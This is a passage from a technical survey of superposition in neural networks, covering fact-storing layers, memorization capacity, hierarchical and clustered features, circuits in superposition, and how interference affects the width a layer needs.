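where C is a constant. The margin is positive once hd exceeds a constant times F log F. With limited precision, the total number of bits is larger than the minimum by one more logarithmic factor.

The best version of this construction needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' layer to store the same number of facts, but 6 to 10 times more than a layer trained by gradient descent. If the inputs or answers are clustered instead of random, the required number of parameters is multiplied by the square of a crowding penalty.

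### When the input is only approximately exclusive

Inside a transformer, the attention layer is supposed to pass only the relevant token to the fact-storing layer, but it also lets through some of the others. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use the stored facts reliably only when the margin was well above zero. By their formula, a margin of 1/2 takes four times as many parameters as a margin just above zero.

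The same noise also affects training. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer transformer that has to find a marked token in a sequence and apply a permutation of V tokens to it. For short sequences, gradient descent succeeds with about V parameters and about V log V training examples, up to logarithmic factors. That is just enough examples to include every token. Longer sequences require a wider network or more examples. The theorem covers only three gradient steps, but Vural and colleagues saw a similar pattern in longer training.

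Other experiments come close to the setting of the counting argument, in which the architecture stays the same and the weights specify the task. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a language model in which one layer stores who wrote which books. The paper reports that replacing this layer with one that stored different authors raised the average loss on other words by only about 3 percent. Garcia and colleagues used the same method to change 10 percent of the facts in a small transformer, with almost no errors on the changed facts or the rest.

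### Memorizing with fewer weights

A network can memorize N labels with far fewer than N weights if the weights are precise enough. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) constructs a network that does this with about √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network has 12 neurons per layer and about √N layers. It packs the labels of many inputs into the binary digits of one weight, and later layers extract the digits one at a time.

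Storing N labels in about √N weights doesn't reduce the total number of bits, because each weight then needs about √N bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with N^(1−a) weights needs about N^a bits per weight, for any a between 0 and 1/2. Ignoring logarithms, a million yes-or-no labels therefore take either a thousand weights of a thousand bits each or a million weights of one bit each.

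For labels with many possible values, they prove a lower bound of order √(N log N). This bound resembles Adler and Shavit's, but it applies to the number of weights, with unlimited precision, whereas Adler and Shavit's applies to the number of neurons, with weights of fixed precision.

Memorizing every case is practical only when few combinations are possible. A table for 1,000 features has 1,000 entries if exactly one is active, and about 500,000 if any two can be active. If the features form ten exclusive groups of 100, with one active in each group, the table has 10²⁰ entries. Adler and Shavit's construction avoids such tables because each AND depends on only two features, whatever else is active.

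### Bits per parameter in trained models

Measurements on trained transformers support the assumption that capacity is a roughly constant number of bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models of different sizes on random data and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.78 bits in small transformers trained on random labels. The constant varies with task and training, but in each case capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

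A table that assigns each of a million inputs one of a million possible answers takes about 20 million bits. At these rates, a model would need 5.5 million to 25 million parameters to store it, even if only one input is active at a time.

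## Parent and child features in a hierarchy

In a hierarchy, a child feature is active only when its parent is, and the children of one parent are often mutually exclusive. For example, a single word can't name both a dog and a cat, although a whole text can mention both.

A hierarchy rules out one of the four combinations of parent and child values, the one in which only the child is active, while positive correlation alone rules out none. The correlation can be weak even when the child always implies the parent. If "animal" is active on 10 percent of inputs and "dog" on 0.1 percent, their correlation is only about 0.09, because most inputs about animals contain no dog.

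If two parent features are mutually exclusive, every descendant of one excludes every descendant of the other, but two mutually exclusive children can have parents that occur together.

### Redundant ANDs

"Dog AND animal" always has the same value as "dog", so a layer that already has "dog" gets this AND for free. As in any exclusive group, the AND of two exclusive siblings is always false. To see how much work this saves, take ten parents with 100 exclusive children each, or 1,010 features in all. (The calculations for this example are made here and do not come from the papers.)

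| Pair of features | Number of pairs | AND if parents can be active together | AND if parents are exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child and its own parent | 1,000 | Same as the child | Same as the child |
| Two siblings | 49,500 | Always false | Always false |
| Two parents | 45 | New feature | Always false |
| A child and another parent | 9,000 | New feature | Always false |
| Children of different parents | 450,000 | New feature | Always false |

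If the parents can be active together, 90 percent of the pairs still give new features, but none do if the parents are mutually exclusive. In that case, the only ANDs worth computing involve a feature from outside the hierarchy, such as "dog AND plural". These ANDs also form a hierarchy, since "dog AND plural" implies "animal AND plural".

The AND of a child and its parent is redundant, but it can still filter out noise. Suppose a neuron receives approximate readings of both features, adds them and subtracts 1. When the parent is active, the neuron passes on the child's reading. When the parent is inactive, the neuron outputs zero unless the errors in the two readings add up to more than 1. An accurate reading of one parent can therefore remove false readings of all its children.

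### Counting connected patterns

For trees where each parent has two children, an exact count improves slightly on Baraniuk and colleagues' limit of 2.5 bits per active feature. The active features form a connected piece that includes the root, and the number of such patterns with k active features is

(1/(k + 1)) · C(2k, k),

where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. These are the Catalan numbers, which grow roughly as 4^k, so a pattern takes about 2 bits per active feature. In a ten-level tree with 1,023 features, there are 16,796 patterns with ten active features, or 14 bits. Any ten of the 1,023 features would take 78 bits.

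The number of bits per active feature rises with the number of children per parent. For b children per parent, it is about log₂(eb) when b is large, or 8.1 bits for 100 children. A hierarchy therefore narrows the choice of active features most when it is deep and each parent has few children.

The hierarchy in the ten-parent example is shallow. If five parents are active with one child each, specifying the ten active features takes 41 bits, compared with 78 for an arbitrary set of ten features. Most of this saving arises because the active children determine which parents are active. Specifying an arbitrary set of five of the 1,000 children would take only 43 bits.

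The decoders of Baraniuk and colleagues can use these counts because they search for the connected pattern that fits best. A network could do something similar over several layers by reading the parents first and using those readings to filter the children. A separate readout for each feature can use the hierarchy only by including the parent's reading in its weighted sum, as the noise filter does.

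### Sharing neurons among children

When parent features are mutually exclusive, a layer can reuse the same neurons for their children. Suppose each parent in the example has its own neuron, and all the parents' children share another 100. Shared neuron 7 then represents "dog" when "animal" is active and "truck" when "vehicle" is. A child's readout adds its parent's neuron to its shared neuron and applies a threshold of 1.5. The layer holds 1,010 features on 110 neurons without error, as long as only one parent is active.

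Suppose the parents can be active together, neuron 12 stands for "cat" and "bus", and a text mentions a dog and a bus. The active neurons are "animal", "vehicle", 7 and 12, so the readouts for "dog", "bus", "cat" and "truck" all respond. A text about a cat and a truck activates the same neurons, so no later layer can distinguish the two texts. With ten active parents and ten different shared neurons, 100 child readouts respond instead of ten, and about 3.6 million different patterns activate the same neurons.

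The on-off codes from the section on exclusive computations reduce the number of neurons further. Nine neurons are enough to give each of 100 children a different set of four, and five are enough to give each of ten parents a different pair.

| Design | Neurons | Exclusive parents | Parents active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 1,010 | Correct | Correct |
| Ten parent neurons, 100 shared child neurons | 110 | Correct | Mixes up children |
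| Compact codes for parents and shared children | 14 | Correct | Mixes up parents and children |
| A separate nine-neuron block for each parent | 90 | Correct | Correct |

If every active parent has an active child, the separate blocks don't need parent neurons, because a parent is active exactly when something in its block is.

Exclusivity accounts for almost all the saving in the 14-neuron design. Thirteen neurons could give 1,000 exclusive children different codes without using the hierarchy. The extra neuron makes the parents easy to read, since each parent's readout uses only two neurons.

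Sharing also depends on the threshold. A purely linear readout adds a contribution from the parent's neurons to one from the child's, so its values for "dog" and "bus" must add up to the same total as its values for "cat" and "truck". A correct readout for "dog" would be 1 for "dog" and 0 for the other three, which makes the first total 1 and the second 0. At least one of the four values must therefore be wrong by 1/4 or more.

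Reusing neurons for computation is harder than reusing them for storage. Suppose each of ten parents has its own module for processing its children, 100 neurons wide, with 10,000 weights between one layer and the next. Together the modules have 100,000 weights, but a shared set of 100 neurons has room for only 10,000. If the modules do unrelated things, a shared layer needs about 316 neurons to hold all the weights at the same precision, even though only one module runs at a time. This is still fewer than the 1,000 neurons that separate modules would use.

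### Circuits in superposition

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes a way to run T small networks, or circuits, inside one large network. Each circuit has n parameters, and the paper assumes that at most k circuits are in use on any input while the rest receive zeros. Bushnaq and Mendel estimate that the large network could run all the circuits with about kTn parameters, ignoring logarithms. It keeps several copies of each circuit's neurons and averages them, so a few misfiring copies have little effect. The construction does not account for correlations between circuits.

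The original error calculation turned out to be wrong for networks with several layers, where noise grew too fast. A 2025 follow-up changed the construction and made its assumptions explicit:

- The number of active circuits, z, is much smaller than D/d, where D is the width of the large network and d is the width of each circuit.
- All the neurons of an inactive circuit are at zero, and small amounts of noise don't switch them on.
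- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

An active circuit leaks a little of its signal into inactive circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights send some of this signal back as noise. The typical error in an active circuit after l layers is about

√((l − 1)zT) · d/D.

This error first appears in the second layer, so experiments with a single layer of computation don't show it. The formula includes T because the weights of all T circuits are present on every input. The follow-up estimates that the network can hold about D²/(z²d²) circuits, again ignoring logarithmic factors, if the error must be small on every input as well as on average.

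For a fixed number of active circuits, the width therefore grows with √T, as the parameter limit suggests. In the ten-module example, the formula requires a width well above 316 if one module is active and well above 1,000 if all ten are, in which case separate modules are the better choice.

The second assumption is a hierarchy constraint in which the parent feature is "this circuit is in use" and the children are the circuit's neurons. If noise could pass freely from one inactive circuit to another, it would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) in each layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons than the network. The construction prevents this by keeping a neuron's input to the ReLU below zero when no active circuit uses that neuron, so the ReLU blocks the noise.

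The researchers tested the construction by setting the weights of a network by hand. It had 557 circuits of four neurons each in layers of 1,000 neurons. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle if its on-indicator, α, was 1, and gave zero if α was 0. Two of the four neurons cleaned up the on-indicator in every layer by computing

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which removes any error smaller than 1/4.

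The average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first three of five rotations, but some circuits failed much sooner. When one circuit was active at a time, all 557 worked for two rotations. When three were active, at least one failed on the first rotation. Noise had pushed some inactive on-indicators past the 1/4 limit, which switched on more neurons. These produced more noise and switched on still more neurons, a process the researchers called a seizure.

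The theory matched the results while T(d/D)² stayed below about 0.004. For this network, that means 250 circuits, which would fit without any superposition. If the same threshold holds for larger networks, one with 10,000 neurons could run 25,000 such circuits, ten times as many as it could hold separately. (This extrapolation is not the researchers'.)

One reader proposed giving each on-indicator more neurons and averaging them before the clean-up step. The reader also suggested recording which circuits are active at the start, before noise builds up, and carrying this record through the layers. The researchers agreed that more neurons might help and that the record would work in their test, where the same circuits stay active throughout. They had wanted a more general method because, in a real network, the results of early layers may determine which circuits run later. In support of early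 switches, the reader cited evidence that language models have features that recognize familiar names and control whether the model looks up facts about them.

A hierarchy could reduce the number of on-indicators a layer needs. In the example with 1,000 children, ten parent signals could switch off whole families of child circuits, and the layer would have room for many neurons per signal. But a parent signal can switch off only the neurons that no active circuit is using. Noise would still pass through neurons that active circuits share with inactive families, unless each family had its own neurons. If only one circuit is active at a time, noise can be avoided entirely, and *Ping pong computation in superposition* gives a zero-error construction for this case.

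### The geometry of hierarchical concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how a trained model arranges a hierarchy in its unembedding vectors, which it compares with its final output to choose the next token. They first whitened these vectors by subtracting the mean and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions.

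Their theory requires, for example, that adding the vector for "animal" to the model's output make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. Every animal word must then have the same overlap with the "animal" vector. The "animal" vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird", and to the difference between those for "mammal" and "animal". This means a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a part orthogonal to it.

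The same structure arises in the usual model of superposition, because the layer's output contains the directions of both "dog" and "animal" whenever "dog" is active. Methods for extracting features may not fully separate the two, which leads to feature absorption, where the extracted "dog" feature also represents "animal" and the extracted "animal" feature fails to activate for some dogs.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In Gemma-2B, they estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts from 70 percent of each concept's words. The remaining words' overlaps with these vectors were close to the predicted values. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words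 by only −0.06. The change for individual word pairs varied by about 1.2 either way.

Near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because random vectors in a large space are also nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same patterns for nonsense categories and for untrained, random unembeddings. Whitening can also make all the word vectors orthogonal if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are words. The average of any three word vectors then has the same dot product with each of them as with itself, so the predicted relation between parent and child holds for any made-up category.

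Park replied that new control tests ruled out these explanations. When a randomly chosen concept replaced the real parent, the orthogonality disappeared. Shuffling the words among the vectors preserved it at first, because a child's words were still a subset of its parent's. But when the researchers estimated each concept from a separate random 70 percent of its words, the shuffled version had a cosine of about −0.2, while the real hierarchy stayed near 0. The critics had also plotted "joy" and "sadness" as orthogonal, but Park calculated a cosine of 0.22 between their vectors. The controls are good evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, though they don't show that the model's computations depend on this geometry.

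Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other in text more often, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance. When they built word vectors from only a fitted exponential curve, they found nearly the same orthogonality between parents and children.

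They also predicted the order in which the main directions of variation appear. In a small hierarchy of organisms, every word has the same sign along the first direction. The second direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Word2vec's word vectors and Gemma's unembeddings largely followed this order. A model with too few dimensions for the whole hierarchy should therefore lose the finest distinctions first.

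### How many dimensions a hierarchy needs

Mutually exclusive children cannot be in superposition if the geometry is exact. If each child's vector has a fixed overlap with its own words and zero overlap with all other words, no child's vector can be a linear combination of the rest. A thousand such children need at least 1,000 dimensions, and Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, could represent at most 2,048 of them. Parents don't necessarily require more dimensions, since a parent's vector can be a linear combination of its children's. (This argument is not in the paper, but follows from its definition.) A model can represent more children only if some of the zero overlaps become small nonzero ones, and then the bounds for exclusive groups apply.

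Park and colleagues' method covers only the final layer and single-token concepts. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) examined middle layers in four models, using hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. They estimated a linear map from the representation of a child, such as "Tokyo", to that of its parent in a later layer, and derived a direction for each parent from this map. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent 75 percent of the time, and adding them changed the model's answer to a chosen new parent 56 percent of the time.

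Both scores peaked when Sakata and colleagues limited the maps to about 150 to 250 dimensions, a small part of the model's 4,096. The same limit applied to maps that chose among as few as four parents and as many as 263, so it is not the minimum needed to store a hierarchy. The useful directions also differed between subjects. Maps trained on one subject could often identify parents in another, but they worked far less well for changing the model's answers. The model may therefore use separate subspaces for different hierarchies, somewhat like the separate blocks above.

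Changing a parent sometimes changed the higher levels too, so the model's answers follow the hierarchy only partly. When Sakata and colleagues edited the model to place the city of Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel, it also favored Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. Across the place names where all three levels should have changed, the edit succeeded 30 percent of the time for the country, 56 percent for the region and 63 percent for the continent.

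### The cost of frequent parents

A parent is active at least as often as any of its children, so it interferes with other features on more inputs. In the ten-parent example, suppose each child is active on 0.1 percent of inputs and a parent is active only when one of its children is. Each parent is then active on 10 percent of inputs. With random directions, a parent adds about 90 times as much average squared error to an unrelated readout as a child does. The ten parents together cause nearly as much interference as all 1,000 children.

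Reserving ten orthogonal dimensions for the parents, and keeping the children's directions out of them, removes the parents' share of the interference. This takes only ten neurons and matches the orthogonal arrangement that Park and colleagues describe. A deep hierarchy has many parents, so it needs more reserved dimensions. In a five-level tree, each active feature at the bottom also has four active ancestors, so up to five times as many features are active. A guarantee that requires a width of order k² log m, where k is the number of active features, would then need up to 25 times as many neurons, unless it were adapted to the hierarchy.

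Parent features also cause errors in computations that use their children. In the universal-AND layer, "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, so it adds an error of about p to the readout for "dog AND plural" when "dog" is active and "plural" is not. The layer can avoid this error by never connecting a neuron to both a child and its parent. This doesn't remove any useful computation, because the AND of a child and its parent is the same as the child.

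## Co-occurring clusters and concentrated interference

A co-occurring cluster concentrates its interference on a few inputs, unlike a frequent parent, which interferes on many. For example, "December", "Christmas", "snow" and "gift" might each appear in 1 percent of texts, but largely in the same 1 percent. Most texts then contain none of these words, and a few contain all four.

### The interference on one readout

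Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the reading of a feature into its own signal and a weighted sum of the other features. Write g_ij for how strongly the readout of feature i responds to feature j. If the readout responds with exactly 1 to its own feature, then

reading of i = x_i + Σ g_ij x_j, summed over all j other than i.

The sum is the interference, and its variance has two parts:

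Σ g_ij² Var(x_j) + Σ g_ij g_il Cov(x_j, x_l),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features j and l. This is one readout's share of the total error in Shi and colleagues' covariance formula. The first part is the variance that independent features would produce. The second part adds to it when two features tend to occur together and the readout responds to both with the same sign. If the signs differ, their contributions partly cancel and the variance falls.

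If the directions are random and independent of which features co-occur, the covariance terms have random signs and average to zero. In the example with 1,000 features, each active on 1 percent of inputs, the variance then averages about 9.9/d, whether the features are independent, form exclusive groups or form clusters.

Clusters can still concentrate the interference in two ways. The number of active features varies more between inputs, so the same average variance comes from many inputs with little interference and a few with a lot. A readout may also respond to all members of a cluster with the same sign, and then the covariance terms add up instead of canceling.

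### A wider swing in the number of active features

When N features are active and their directions are random, the interference on a readout is typically about √(N/d). In the clustered version of the example, where the features form 100 clusters of ten and all ten features in a cluster fire together, N is at least 30 on about 8 percent of inputs. With independent features, N is that large on about two inputs in ten million, and with the ten exclusive groups it never is.

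To see the effect on readouts, suppose a layer of 400 neurons stores the 1,000 features in random directions, and each readout has a threshold of 1/2. If the interference follows a normal distribution, an input with ten active features causes about 0.8 false detections on average. An input with twenty causes about 12, and one with thirty causes about 33. (These figures and the table are calculated here and do not come from the papers.)

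| | Independent | Exclusive groups | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 30 or more active features | 2 in 10 million | 0 | 8% |
| Average squared interference | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Average false detections per input | 1.4 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Limit on active features that covers 99.9% of inputs | 21 | 10 | 50 |

Clustered features cause about four times as many false detections as independent features, although the average squared interference is the same. About 95 percent of these false detections occur on the 26 percent of inputs with at least twenty active features.

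Crowding has a larger effect on ANDs because the number of active pairs grows with the square of N. Clustered inputs average 94.5 active pairs, about twice the average for the other two distributions. The number varies widely between inputs, since one active cluster gives 45 active pairs and three give 435.

### How the required width depends on k

Li and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be for k active features, in the limit where k and m/k are both large. In their model of random directions and random patterns, each pair of features has a readout that computes the AND of the two features by adding their readings and applying a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is, so the obvious threshold is 3/2. The width d counts only the neurons that store the features, not the readout units.

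The answer depends on the standard of success. The table gives the widths when ln k is small compared with ln m.

| Standard | Threshold of 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The fraction of wrong outputs approaches 0 | d much larger than k | d much larger than k |
| All outputs are right with probability approaching 1 | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |
| The expected number of wrong outputs approaches 0 | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
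| All outputs are right on every pattern | order k² ln m | – |

The figure of 8k ln m comes from pairs with one active feature. The active feature contributes 1 to the pair's sum, so the inactive feature's reading must stay below 1/2. The largest of nearly m inactive readings is about √(2 ln m) · √(k/d), and setting this equal to 1/2 gives d = 8k ln m.

A higher threshold helps because there are many more inactive features than active ones, so the highest inactive reading is much further from its correct value than the lowest active reading is. With a threshold close to 2, an inactive reading can rise to almost 1 without causing an error, and the required width falls by a factor of four.

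Recovering single features also takes 2k ln m neurons with the best threshold, so in this limit computing all the ANDs takes no more width than recovering their inputs. The difference is larger when m is closer to k. If m = k⁴, recovering the features takes 18k ln k neurons and computing the ANDs takes 50k ln k.

The first standard in the table is very weak because almost all pairs consist of two inactive features and are easy to get right. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, the layer made at least one error on 85 percent of simulated inputs. The expected number of errors per input was 427, but the expected fraction of wrong outputs was only about 7 in 10²².

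### Errors that arrive together

Bringing the expected number of errors close to zero takes twice the width needed to avoid errors on almost all inputs, because different ANDs share readings and one bad reading can cause many errors at once.

For example, suppose ten features are active and a million are inactive in a layer of 1,000 neurons. The active features typically throw each reading off by √(10/1000) = 0.1. If "dog" is active and reads exactly 1, an inactive feature needs a reading above 0.5 to produce a false AND with it. That is five times the typical error, so on average fewer than one of the million inactive features reaches it. If interference raises the reading of "dog" to 1.3, a reading above 0.2 is enough, so this one error causes about 23,000 false ANDs on the same input.

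Errors were also concentrated in a minority of inputs in the simulations. With 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴ and a threshold of 3/2, a layer 10 percent wider than the predicted transition made no errors on 78 percent of inputs. The expected number of errors per input was 31, so the inputs with errors had about 140 each on average. When such failures are rare, testing can easily miss them. In another setting, the average number of errors estimated from 4,096 simulated inputs was 0.06, but the exact calculation gave 0.33.

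This interference occurs with random patterns, and clusters make it worse because every reading becomes noisier at once when many features are active. With thirty active features in the layer of 1,000 neurons, the typical error rises from 0.1 to 0.17. Even if the reading for "dog" is exactly 1, about 1,900 of the million inactive features now have readings above 0.5 and produce a false AND with it. The same is true of each of the other 29 active features.

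### The price of crowded inputs

Li and colleagues' results assume random patterns but also apply to clusters if the directions are random, because any set of k random directions is statistically like any other. Clusters change the value of k that the layer has to handle.

Since the required width is roughly proportional to k, the limits in the first table give the relative widths. To cover 99.9 percent of inputs in the example, a layer must handle 50 active features with clusters, 21 with independent features and 10 with exclusive groups. Clusters therefore require about 2.4 times as much width as independent features and five times as much as exclusive groups. Accepting failures on 1 percent of inputs lowers the limits for clusters and independent features to 40 and 18, which only reduces the ratio between them to about 2.2.

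At a fixed width, the effect on the number of features is larger. Li and colleagues show that the largest possible ln m is proportional to d/k. If k triples, this maximum falls to a third of its value, so the largest possible m falls to its cube root. By this rule, a layer just wide enough for a million features with ten active could hold only a hundred features with thirty active.

Crowding also makes it hard to choose a threshold. The best threshold increases with the typical interference √(k/d), so one tuned for ten active features is too low for thirty. The extra features matter even if no readout uses them. Li and colleagues prove that independent activity from other sources raises the required width in proportion to the total activity. If only a quarter of the active directions belong to features that the readouts use, the layer must be four times as wide as it would be if only those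 directions were active.

The next layer may be affected more strongly. If it receives all the ANDs in superposition, its input has one active direction for each active pair, and its width must grow with that number. Going from one active cluster to three raises the number of active directions from 45 to 435. But if the features in each cluster always fire together, these 435 ANDs include only six different functions, three for single clusters and three for pairs of clusters. Computing only those six would avoid most of the extra width in the next layer.

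These comparisons are more reliable than the widths, because Li and colleagues' constants apply only in the limit of large k. Their full formula for recovering features gives about 340 neurons for ten active features out of 1,000, and about 1,200 for thirty, which is more than one neuron per feature. The widths approach the limit slowly. For ANDs with m = k⁴, they calculate that a 99 percent chance of no errors requires 2.2 times the transition width when k is 64, and still 1.22 times when k is about a million.

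### Overlaps that add up inside a cluster

So far, the directions had nothing to do with the clusters. Suppose now that a cluster has c members and that every two of them have the same positive overlap r. When all the members but one are active, the inactive member's reading is

(c − 1) r.

The reading r(c − 1) must stay below the threshold of 1/2, so for a cluster of ten, r must be below 0.056. If the overlaps had random signs instead, the reading would typically be about r√(c − 1), and r could be three times as large.

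The gap widens as clusters grow. The table shows the inactive member's reading at r = 0.03, the typical size of a random overlap in a layer of about a thousand neurons.

| Members in the cluster | Overlaps with the same sign | Overlaps with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 0.30 |

The variance formula gives the same result for a readout outside the cluster. If the readout responds to all c members with strength r and the members always fire together, they contribute c²r² times the variance of one feature, compared with cr² times if they were independent.

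If the features in a cluster always fire together, overlaps between them only strengthen correct readings, because no feature is inactive while the others are active. Errors come from exceptions such as "Christmas in July", where the readout for "December" may also respond. Prieto and colleagues found that training can use overlaps that usually help.

Interference is worst when the adversary described earlier chooses the active features after seeing the directions. In Li and colleagues' proof for ANDs, this adversary activates one of the two features in the AND along with the k − 1 others that overlap most with the readout, which produces the k² in the last row of the earlier table. For example, with a million random directions in 1,000 neurons, the nine features that overlap most with a given feature have overlaps of about 0.14 each. Together they raise that feature's reading by about 1.3,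 whereas nine random features would typically change it by about 0.1.

A cluster whose members all overlap positively has the same effect as this adversary, and it occurs in ordinary data. The pattern-counting bound showed that random directions are unlikely to produce such a cluster, since a width of order k log m is enough when only one cluster is active at a time. Interference therefore grows in proportion to k only if the directions are related to the clusters, and training can create that relation.

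The universal-AND layer's error grows this way by design, because its connections between features and neurons are all positive. The error is about (k − 1)p, where k is the number of active features and p is the fraction of neurons each feature connects to. With p = 1/100, the error is 0.09 for ten active features, 0.29 for thirty and 0.59 for sixty.

If exactly ten features are always active, as in the exclusive groups, a readout can correct for this by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.59. With clusters the correction would have to differ from input to input. (This comparison is not from the papers.)

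### Keeping co-occurring features apart

A network can avoid the problem by giving features that occur together directions that don't overlap. The neurons of a small circuit are often active together, so *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the 2025 follow-up described in the section on hierarchies, places them on separate neurons of the large network. Two neurons from different circuits may share at most one of the large network's neurons. The construction also reshuffles these assignments at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

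Each circuit neuron has S copies in the large network, and each active circuit that shares one of them contributes an error of up to 1/S. The typical error in a layer grows as √z, where z is the number of active circuits, but a circuit that shares neurons with all the active circuits gets an error of up to z/S.

The test described earlier used 557 circuits of four neurons each in layers of 1,000. At that size, the rule of at most one shared neuron limits S to 11. Three active neighbors at full strength then cause an error of at least 0.27, compared with a typical error of about 0.11. The test's circuits could only remove errors of up to 0.25. These figures are calculated from the post's formulas. The post adds that when circuits do similar things, their errors can add up systematically instead of randomly.

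Trained networks may find such arrangements too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two random features from one set and none from the other. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within each set, and some were very large and negative. The largest overlaps were thus between features that never occur together, where they do no harm. Olah and colleagues describe the note as very preliminary, and their inputs had only two active features, far fewer than a large cluster would have.

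A readout can also subtract the overlap shared by its cluster. Suppose each member's direction is the sum of a part shared by the whole cluster and a part of its own, and the members' own parts are orthogonal. A readout that uses only a member's own part gets no interference from the rest of the cluster, even if the overlap r is large. Rescaling the readout to give 1 for its own feature magnifies all other noise by 1/√(1 − r), or about 3.2 times for r = 0.9. This method takes about c dimensions for a cluster of c features, so it is practical only if the layer can reuse those dimensions for other clusters.

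### One direction for the whole cluster

Clusters also have an advantage, since their features carry far fewer bits than the same number of independent features. If the features in a cluster always fire together, the layer can store them in a single direction. An input with three active clusters then has three active directions instead of 30, and crowded inputs are no longer a problem.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains the drawback with a made-up word. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save effort by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But describing a tree by itself would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", which needs only one word for a tree by itself. If two features always occur together in the data, no method can tell them apart.

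A layer can combine the two approaches by storing one direction for each cluster and one for each member's exceptions. In the example, this raises the number of stored directions from 1,000 to 1,100, which hardly affects the required width. To read out a member, the layer subtracts the reading for its exceptions from the reading for its cluster.

Suppose each member of a cluster of ten is missing with probability q when the cluster fires. With separate directions for the members, 10(1 − q) directions are active on average, compared with 1 + 10q when the layer uses a cluster direction and exceptions. For q = 0.1, the numbers are nine and two. Subtracting one reading from another doubles the variance of the noise, so the cluster direction reduces the noise only if

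2(1 + 10q) < 10(1 − q),

or q below about 0.27. Members can therefore be missing fairly often before separate directions become the better choice. (This estimate counts only the noise from the cluster's own directions and is not from the paper.)

The saving applies to typical inputs, not to the worst case. Peng and colleagues prove that if every combination of K features can occur at enough different strengths, any other well-behaved set of directions that describes all inputs exactly needs at least K active directions on some of them. A set with fewer directions in total would need at least 2K on some inputs.

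### Acting on the cluster and telling its members apart

Clustering makes it easier to compute with a cluster as a whole. Suppose three clusters of ten features are active in a layer of 1,000 neurons, and each feature has its own random direction. Reading a single feature gives a typical error of √(29/1000) = 0.17. The average of all ten readings in a cluster has a typical error of about 0.045 from the other two clusters. Reading a single feature that accurately would take about 14 times as many neurons.

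A layer can compute an AND such as "winter holidays AND shopping" from these averages, and the error then depends on the number of active clusters instead of active features. The average also tolerates exceptions, since one missing member lowers it by only a tenth.

An AND such as "Christmas AND NOT December" is harder because it depends on the difference between two features in the same cluster, which usually have the same value. If their directions have overlap r, a readout for the difference receives a signal proportional to 1 − r, while the noise from other clusters shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − r). The width needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.9, telling the two features apart takes ten times as many neurons as it would with orthogonal directions.

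## What trained networks do with correlated features

When features are correlated, as "Christmas" and "December" are, small networks sometimes learn to keep their directions apart and sometimes learn to put them close together, depending on the task and on how many dimensions the layer has available.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, using the correlated and anticorrelated sets described earlier. Most of the networks had two neurons, so each feature's direction lay in a plane. When there was enough room, training put correlated features at right angles, so that neither interfered with reading the other. With less room, it gave them neighboring directions. With less still, it merged each pair a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2, and the network did not represent the difference between them.

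Anticorrelated features tended to point in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference between them.

Merging also depended on how often the features were active. In one experiment, a network represented three pairs of correlated features with two neurons. When the features were rarely active, their six directions formed a hexagon, with each pair on neighboring corners. As the features became active more often, the two directions in each pair moved closer until they merged. The network then did the same as principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

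A larger network trained on two sets of correlated features made the features within each set nearly orthogonal, although the layer as a whole was in superposition. If large models do the same, the features active on any one kind of input would hardly interfere with each other. The data were artificial, so these results don't show what happens with the looser correlations of real text.

### Interference that helps

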